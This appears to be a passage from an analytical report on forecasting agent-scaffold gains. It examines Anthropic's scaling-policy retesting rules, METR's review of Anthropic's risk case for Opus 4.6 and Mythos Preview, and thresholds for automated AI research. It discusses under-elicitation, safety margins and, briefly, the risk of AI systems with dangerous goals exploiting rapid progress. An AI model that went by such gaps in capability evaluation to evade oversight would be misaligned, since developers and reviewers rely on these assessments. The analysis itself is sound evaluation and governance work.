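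AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will automate coding and later research, also uses growth in time horizons, and readers can replace its assumptions with their own. Readers who speed up that growth to allow for better scaffolds would be counting scaffold gains twice, unless they expect scaffolds to improve faster than before. Other assumptions affect the model's forecast more. According to METR's January post, changing the one parameter that sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last can move the model's date for an automated coder between 2028 and 2050.

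The trend also roughly limits how large scaffold gains can be, because new models and new scaffolds together have recently multiplied horizons by about 1.7 every three months. The scaffolds METR used can't have contributed more than that on average unless the models were getting worse, and they probably contributed far less. It is therefore implausible that scaffolds alone typically double horizons in three months, though they could occasionally do so.

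Results for a single scaffold show how much of a trend comes from models. Guo and colleagues report that scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 52.8% to 76.8% between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold. In Anthropic's own scaffolds, scores rose from 63.7% to 80.9%. The increase was larger in mini-SWE-agent, in both percentage points and logits. Anthropic's scaffold work may have raised its scores at each date, but it doesn't seem to have made them rise faster. The runs had different reasoning settings, so this comparison is approximate.

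A forecaster still has good reason to add a scaffold gain to some trends. If every point was measured with the same unchanging scaffold, the trend leaves out scaffold progress, which a forecast for real products has to include. A trend measured with simple scaffolds may also understate the performance users already get, which calls for a one-time correction to the trend's level, not a faster rate. If automated search makes scaffolds improve faster than before, the forecaster can add the difference between the new and old rates.

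### How an earlier forecast turned out

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research predicted how a frontier model's Elo rating, which comes from head-to-head comparisons between models, would rise with its release date. They then used the rating to predict benchmark scores. For SWE-bench Verified at the beginning of 2026, they forecast 54% for general-purpose agents with little elicitation and 87% for the best agents. Another version of the forecast gives 55% and 85%.

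They started from a large gap. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the low-elicitation score was 33% and the high one was 62.2%. By the forecast date, Anthropic had released Opus 4.5, which makes a reasonable test:

| | Simple scaffold | Highly developed scaffold | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the starting point | 33% | 62.2% | 29 points (1.2 logits) |
| Forecast for early 2026 | 54% | 87% | 33 points (1.7 logits) |
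| Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 80.9% | 4 points (0.25 logits) |

The high forecast was 6 points too high, which is fairly good for a prediction made almost a year ahead, but the low forecast was 23 points too low. Models other than Opus 4.5 also scored high with only a command line. *SWE-ABS* (2026) lists Gemini 3 Pro at 74.2% and GPT-5.2 at 71.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4 had already reached 64.8% by July 2025. The forecast was most wrong about the gap, which almost disappeared instead of widening slightly.

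Part of the explanation is that newer models do much of what earlier scaffolds did for them, especially when they can reason at length before acting. Apollo Research noted that its method did not account for recent advances in using more compute at inference, and some of the authors therefore thought the estimates were too low. The 76.8% for Opus 4.5 comes from a run with extended reasoning. At a medium setting it scored 74.4%, which is 20 points above the forecast.

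The two simple scaffolds also differed. Apollo Research used its own, while the later scores come from mini-SWE-agent, whose developers knew the benchmark well. A poor interface in the older scaffold could have made the original gap look larger. At the upper end of that gap, 62.2% is well above 53.6%, the highest score Guo and colleagues list for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It may have come from an unusually expensive or heavily tuned agent, though we can't tell from the score alone.

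Higher scores explain only a small part of the change, because the gap also shrank by about four-fifths in logits.

The benchmark's tests also affect the comparison. When SWE-ABS added stronger tests, Opus 4.5's score at medium reasoning fell from 74.4% to 58.0%, close to the low forecast. The forecast was still wrong, because it was about scores on the original tests, but the drop suggests that the simple agents had improved less at writing correct code than their scores implied. SWE-ABS doesn't list a result for Anthropic's own scaffold, so the gap between it and the simple agents under the stronger tests is unknown.

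The forecast was about new models, so it doesn't directly test how much a fixed model gains in three months. But it does show that a scaffold gap measured on one model can be wrong for another. Adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap of 1.2 logits to Opus 4.5's 76.8% would predict a score of 92% in a highly developed scaffold, 11 points more than Anthropic reported.

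## Using the estimate to judge near-term automation

Developers forecast scaffold gains partly to decide whether a model's safeguards will still be adequate some months after testing. From May 2025 to February 2026, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to retest models as elicitation improved and to estimate how much more improvement to expect.

### Retesting after six months of elicitation

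Anthropic had to give a comprehensive assessment to any model that was "notably more capable" than the last model to receive one. A model met this threshold if it had four times the effective compute, which combines training compute with better algorithms, or if six months' worth of "finetuning and other capability elicitation methods" had accumulated. A footnote defines these methods broadly enough to include agent scaffolding. The rule also covered existing models, so one could need retesting only because the software around it had improved. Anthropic used calendar time for the second criterion because it had no way to measure how much the methods had helped.

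In the assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold without "surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Researchers had to consider the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts that a realistic attacker could use. They also had to forecast informally how much widely available elicitation techniques would improve and how the model would score on the same tasks at the next round of testing. If Anthropic could not make its case, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

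These rules suit a forecast about attackers better than one about automated research. Anthropic defined "widely accessible" techniques as those a moderately resourced group could use without confidential information or much custom infrastructure. But a model that takes over research jobs at Anthropic will use Anthropic's own scaffolds, which may be better than anything public. One of Anthropic's experimental scaffolds more than doubled Opus 4.6's kernel speedup.

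According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4), the company extended the original three-month interval to six months in October 2024 because teams were prioritizing frequent tests over thorough ones. In the same revision, it dropped rules about using 1% of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer below each threshold. It said the science of evaluation was too immature to predict how large a buffer should be.

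Anthropic (2026) also acknowledges in its history of the policy that some early evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason in steps or taking the best of several answers. It believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. An Anthropic employee, commenting on the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, said more bluntly that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the models were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to bring them over.

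That defense works only while the gap to a threshold is much larger than any plausible elicitation gain. By February 2026, Anthropic was describing the entry-level researcher threshold as increasingly difficult to rule out, so an error in the forecast could matter much more.

Six months is also long enough for an unusually large gain. Suppose a forecaster expects a median horizon gain of 1.1× over three months, with a 90th percentile of 2×, and treats successive quarters as independent. Over six months, the median becomes 1.2× and the 90th percentile 2.8×. There would then be a 10% chance that a 12-hour horizon had grown to 34 hours or more by the time a new test was due.

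### What version 3 kept

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and kept a regular schedule, but version 3.4 has neither the six-month trigger nor the forecasting rule. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. It must also publish an analysis between reports if it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks. An old model with a much better scaffold doesn't clearly meet either condition, so Anthropic might not cover it until the next regular report.

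The threshold for automated research also became much higher. Version 2.2 required only the ability to replace one entry-level researcher. Version 3.4 requires either that Anthropic's models be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or that AI cause a dramatic acceleration, such as a doubling of the pace of AI progress. A forecast that a model could replace an entry-level researcher is still useful evidence, but it is no longer enough to show that the threshold would be met.

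Other rules on elicitation mostly concern the scaffold a model has when the developer tests it. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024) aimed for new evaluations after every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* called for testing with the best scaffolds then available. The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Signatories agree to match both the elicitation a relevant attacker could achieve and the scaffolds and tools people are expected to use with the model. They must also allow a safety margin for under-elicitation and for capability improvements after the assessment, and they need some forecast of those improvements to choose a sensible margin.

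### From one entry-level job to a "very low" risk

The February 2026 decision on Opus 4.6 shows how much can depend on such a forecast. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from automated research and development as very low. The risk is that AI could speed up technical fields enough to upset the balance of power within or between countries, or that AI systems with dangerous goals could use such rapid progress to cause catastrophic harm.

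METR's review sets out Anthropic's case, which amounts to four steps:

1. Staff do not expect Opus 4.6 to become an entry-level replacement within three months, even with modest scaffold improvements.
2. A model that cannot easily do an entry-level researcher's job is not close to fully automating AI research.
3. AI research is an early proxy for other fields, so the model is not close to automating those either.
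4. The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is therefore very low.

METR graded Anthropic's reasoning separately from whether it agreed with each claim:

| Claim | Anthropic's reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at or very close to full automation of research in key fields | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
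| The risk of a catastrophe from this source is very low | Significant issues | Yes |

METR therefore accepted the starting point and the conclusion, but doubted that one was enough to establish the other.

The first step depends on the staff survey, whose lowest answer covered everything below 50%. The policy also gives no number for "unlikely". A developer therefore needs to decide what probability it will accept before it asks for a forecast.

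Step two is fairly safe as a claim about full automation, because a system that could do all of a company's research could presumably do the work of its junior researchers.

The third step needs more support. METR thought AI research was probably an early proxy, but wanted Anthropic to make the case explicitly. Evidence might include trials of how much AI helps people in each field, comparisons with human experts, or reports from specialists who had tried to automate their own work. METR did not investigate the claim deeply because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

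Scaffolds are another reason to check each field separately. Coding agents already have good tools, but an agent in another science might lack a basic tool and improve a lot once it has one.

METR's most important objection was to the fourth step, because AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it. METR's example is AI systems that do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyze the results while people still choose the research direction.

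A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. If people keep a share *h* of the original working time and AI does the rest *s* times as fast, then

speedup = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose people do 20% of the work and AI does the other 80% ten times as fast. Each project then takes 28% of its original time, a speedup of 3.6×, even though the AI cannot take over anyone's whole job. Doubling the AI's speed would raise the speedup only to 4.2×. A scaffold that let the AI check its own work, and so halved the human share to 10%, would instead raise it to 5.3×. These figures leave out other delays, such as waiting for computing power, but they show why a forecast should cover how much human help an agent needs as well as its success rate.

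METR accepted the conclusion about Opus 4.6 largely because of outside evidence. It had its own measurements of the model, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating any dangerous field of research. Anthropic also gave METR private information, including examples of the model's mistakes. METR considered this information meaningful but insufficient. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

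Much of that outside evidence was unavailable when Anthropic had to decide. Public use can confirm a launch decision only after it has been made. It is also imperfect evidence about the three-month forecast, because outsiders wouldn't necessarily hear about the best scaffolds inside Anthropic.

The review took about two months, from March 6 until METR published its findings on May 8 (METR, 2026). By then Anthropic had described Mythos Preview, a stronger model that the review did not cover. Anthropic could have vetoed publication under the terms of the pilot, but it did not, and it redacted nothing. METR recommended tracking measures that might give earlier warning, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI research.

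### From fourfold productivity to less than double the pace

With Mythos Preview, Anthropic addressed more directly the possibility that AI could speed up research without replacing researchers. By then the threshold included a doubling of the pace of AI progress, which in the original wording of version 3 could have meant either twice as much progress in AI capabilities each year or twice as much output from each researcher. On April 2, 2026, five days before publishing the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic specified that it meant progress in capabilities.

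That choice mattered because technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure is the geometric mean of answers that varied widely. Mythos Preview would apparently have crossed a threshold of doubled productivity. Anthropic said that readers had pointed out the ambiguity and that the new wording didn't significantly change the policy. The chosen meaning fits the danger Anthropic describes, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

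The difference between the two meanings is large. In the policy's example, a year of normal progress combines a threefold increase in computing power with a threefold improvement in algorithms, for a ninefold increase. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold increase.

Anthropic first checked whether its models were improving faster than before. It combined hundreds of benchmarks into one capability score, fitted a line to its best models' scores over time, and compared the slope before and after a chosen date. With three different dates, the later slope was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one. The range is wide because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely and each line depended on only a few models.

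Most of that range is above a doubling, so Anthropic had to show that AI was not the cause. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with the people who had made the advances, who attributed the gains to human research done without significant help from the models available at the time. Anthropic acknowledged that this was the evidence it could least support in public, because the details were commercially sensitive, but it gave external reviewers more information.

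Anthropic also pointed out that the measurement is backward-looking. Any help from AI in building Mythos Preview would have come from earlier models, so the faster trend is weak evidence about Mythos Preview's own effect on research. For the same reason, the trend can't rule out a large effect on later models.

The staff's productivity estimates concern Mythos Preview itself. Anthropic argued that a fourfold productivity gain would not make progress four times as fast, because promising ideas still have to be tested in large experiments that need computing power. It put the overall speedup below 2× and estimated that reaching 2× this way would take a productivity gain of about 40×.

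Anthropic did not publish the elasticity behind this estimate, which describes how strongly progress responds to researchers' output. An approximate value follows if we assume that progress is proportional to productivity raised to a constant power ε:

40^ε = 2, so ε = ln 2 / ln 40 ≈ 0.19

At that value, a fourfold productivity gain would make progress only about 1.3 times as fast. Other values give quite different results:

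| Elasticity (ε) | Speedup from 4× productivity | Productivity needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 1.3× | 40× |
| 0.3 | 1.5× | 10× |
| 0.4 | 1.7× | 5.7× |
| 0.5 | 2× | 4× |

The speedup stays below 2× as long as ε is below 0.5, so Anthropic's conclusion could hold even if its estimate of ε is fairly far off. The fourfold figure may also be too high, as developers' estimates were in METR's 2025 trial. But if researchers suddenly became more efficient at using their computing power, ε could be higher than we would expect from past experience.

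Under the same formula, with ε at 0.19, a scaffold that increased productivity from 4× to 6× would raise the speedup only from 1.3× to 1.4×. Three months of ordinary scaffold work would therefore be very unlikely to double the pace of progress by making existing researchers more productive. The formula is least reliable if a scaffold lets AI work without those researchers, because a company could then run thousands of extra research agents, limited mainly by computing power.

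Anthropic thought narrower abilities were unlikely to produce a dramatic acceleration. Because so much talent and computing power already goes into improving models, it thought AI would have to replace many senior researchers or be extraordinarily good at some central part of the work. It expected staff to notice such extraordinary skill easily. This partly answers METR's objection, but it rests mostly on Anthropic's judgment about its own research. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

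### What happened over the following months

Later evidence is consistent with both decisions, though most of it comes from the models' developers. According to Webull's summary of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast. Claude was writing a large majority of the code Anthropic merged into its production systems. The company again lowered its confidence, partly because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. It rated the risk from automated research as low, up from very low in February.

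That assessment soon went out of date. It covered events only up to July 15, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led.

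This was a large change, but leading 26% of the work doesn't mean replacing 26% of the researchers. Claude could lead many well-defined tasks while people in every role still handled the ambiguous parts of the work. The share could also rise without any improvement in Claude's ability if staff became more willing to delegate. Anthropic may still have been right in February to expect no entry-level replacement within three months, but the figure suggests that such a forecast needs frequent updating.

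OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. This is a narrower claim than entry-level replacement. OpenAI's definition leaves out managing ambiguous week-long work, which Anthropic's staff had considered a weakness of Mythos Preview.

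According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, people also intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. OpenAI reported a 35% success rate on tasks of that length in October. If both figures count successes in the same way, the agents finished fewer than 18% of these tasks without help. Better scaffolds could remove the need for some of that help, for instance by running a check that a person now has to request.

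The overall pace of AI progress is harder to interpret. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it again found no sustained doubling. METR estimated a 1.9-fold speedup for Anthropic's models, which is close to a doubling, but the estimate covers every cause of progress, including more staff and computing power, so we can't tell from it how much of the speedup came from AI.

A steady pace of progress wouldn't rule out a large contribution from AI either, because research problems could be getting harder at the same time. In July Anthropic decided that its threshold would not be met if the overall pace was constant or slowing, even if AI had made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. The threshold is meant to detect the start of a feedback loop, and Anthropic reasoned that a constant or slowing trend might simply continue. A government that wants to know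 how much research AI already does would need a different measure.

### Why the scaffold's share remains unknown

None of these results tests the original forecast for Opus 4.6, which was about one fixed model. An early version of Mythos Preview, a better model, became available inside Anthropic less than three weeks after the Opus 4.6 launch, and engineers then had little reason to spend three months finding the best possible scaffold for Opus 4.6. More new models arrived before August, so the rise from under 1% to 26% reflects changes in models, scaffolds and staff habits together.

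A developer could separate the first two with a small experiment. It would keep a sample of February's research tasks and run the old and new models in both the February and August scaffolds, within the same inference budget. Suppose this gave the following success rates, which are invented:

| | February scaffold | August scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| February model | 1% | 4% |
| August model | 14% | 26% |

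The total improvement is 25 points. The new scaffold adds 3 points to the old model and 12 to the new one, so its share of the total depends on which model it is measured with. The 3-point gain is the one to compare with the three-month forecast made in February, after adjusting for the longer period. The 12-point gain measures how much the scaffold helps with the work people can delegate in August.

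The experiment requires running the old model in the new scaffold, which companies have little commercial reason to do once a better model is available. Anthropic could run this test cheaply by repeating a few dozen research tasks three months after each launch. After several launches, it would have a record of actual scaffold gains to compare with its staff's forecasts.
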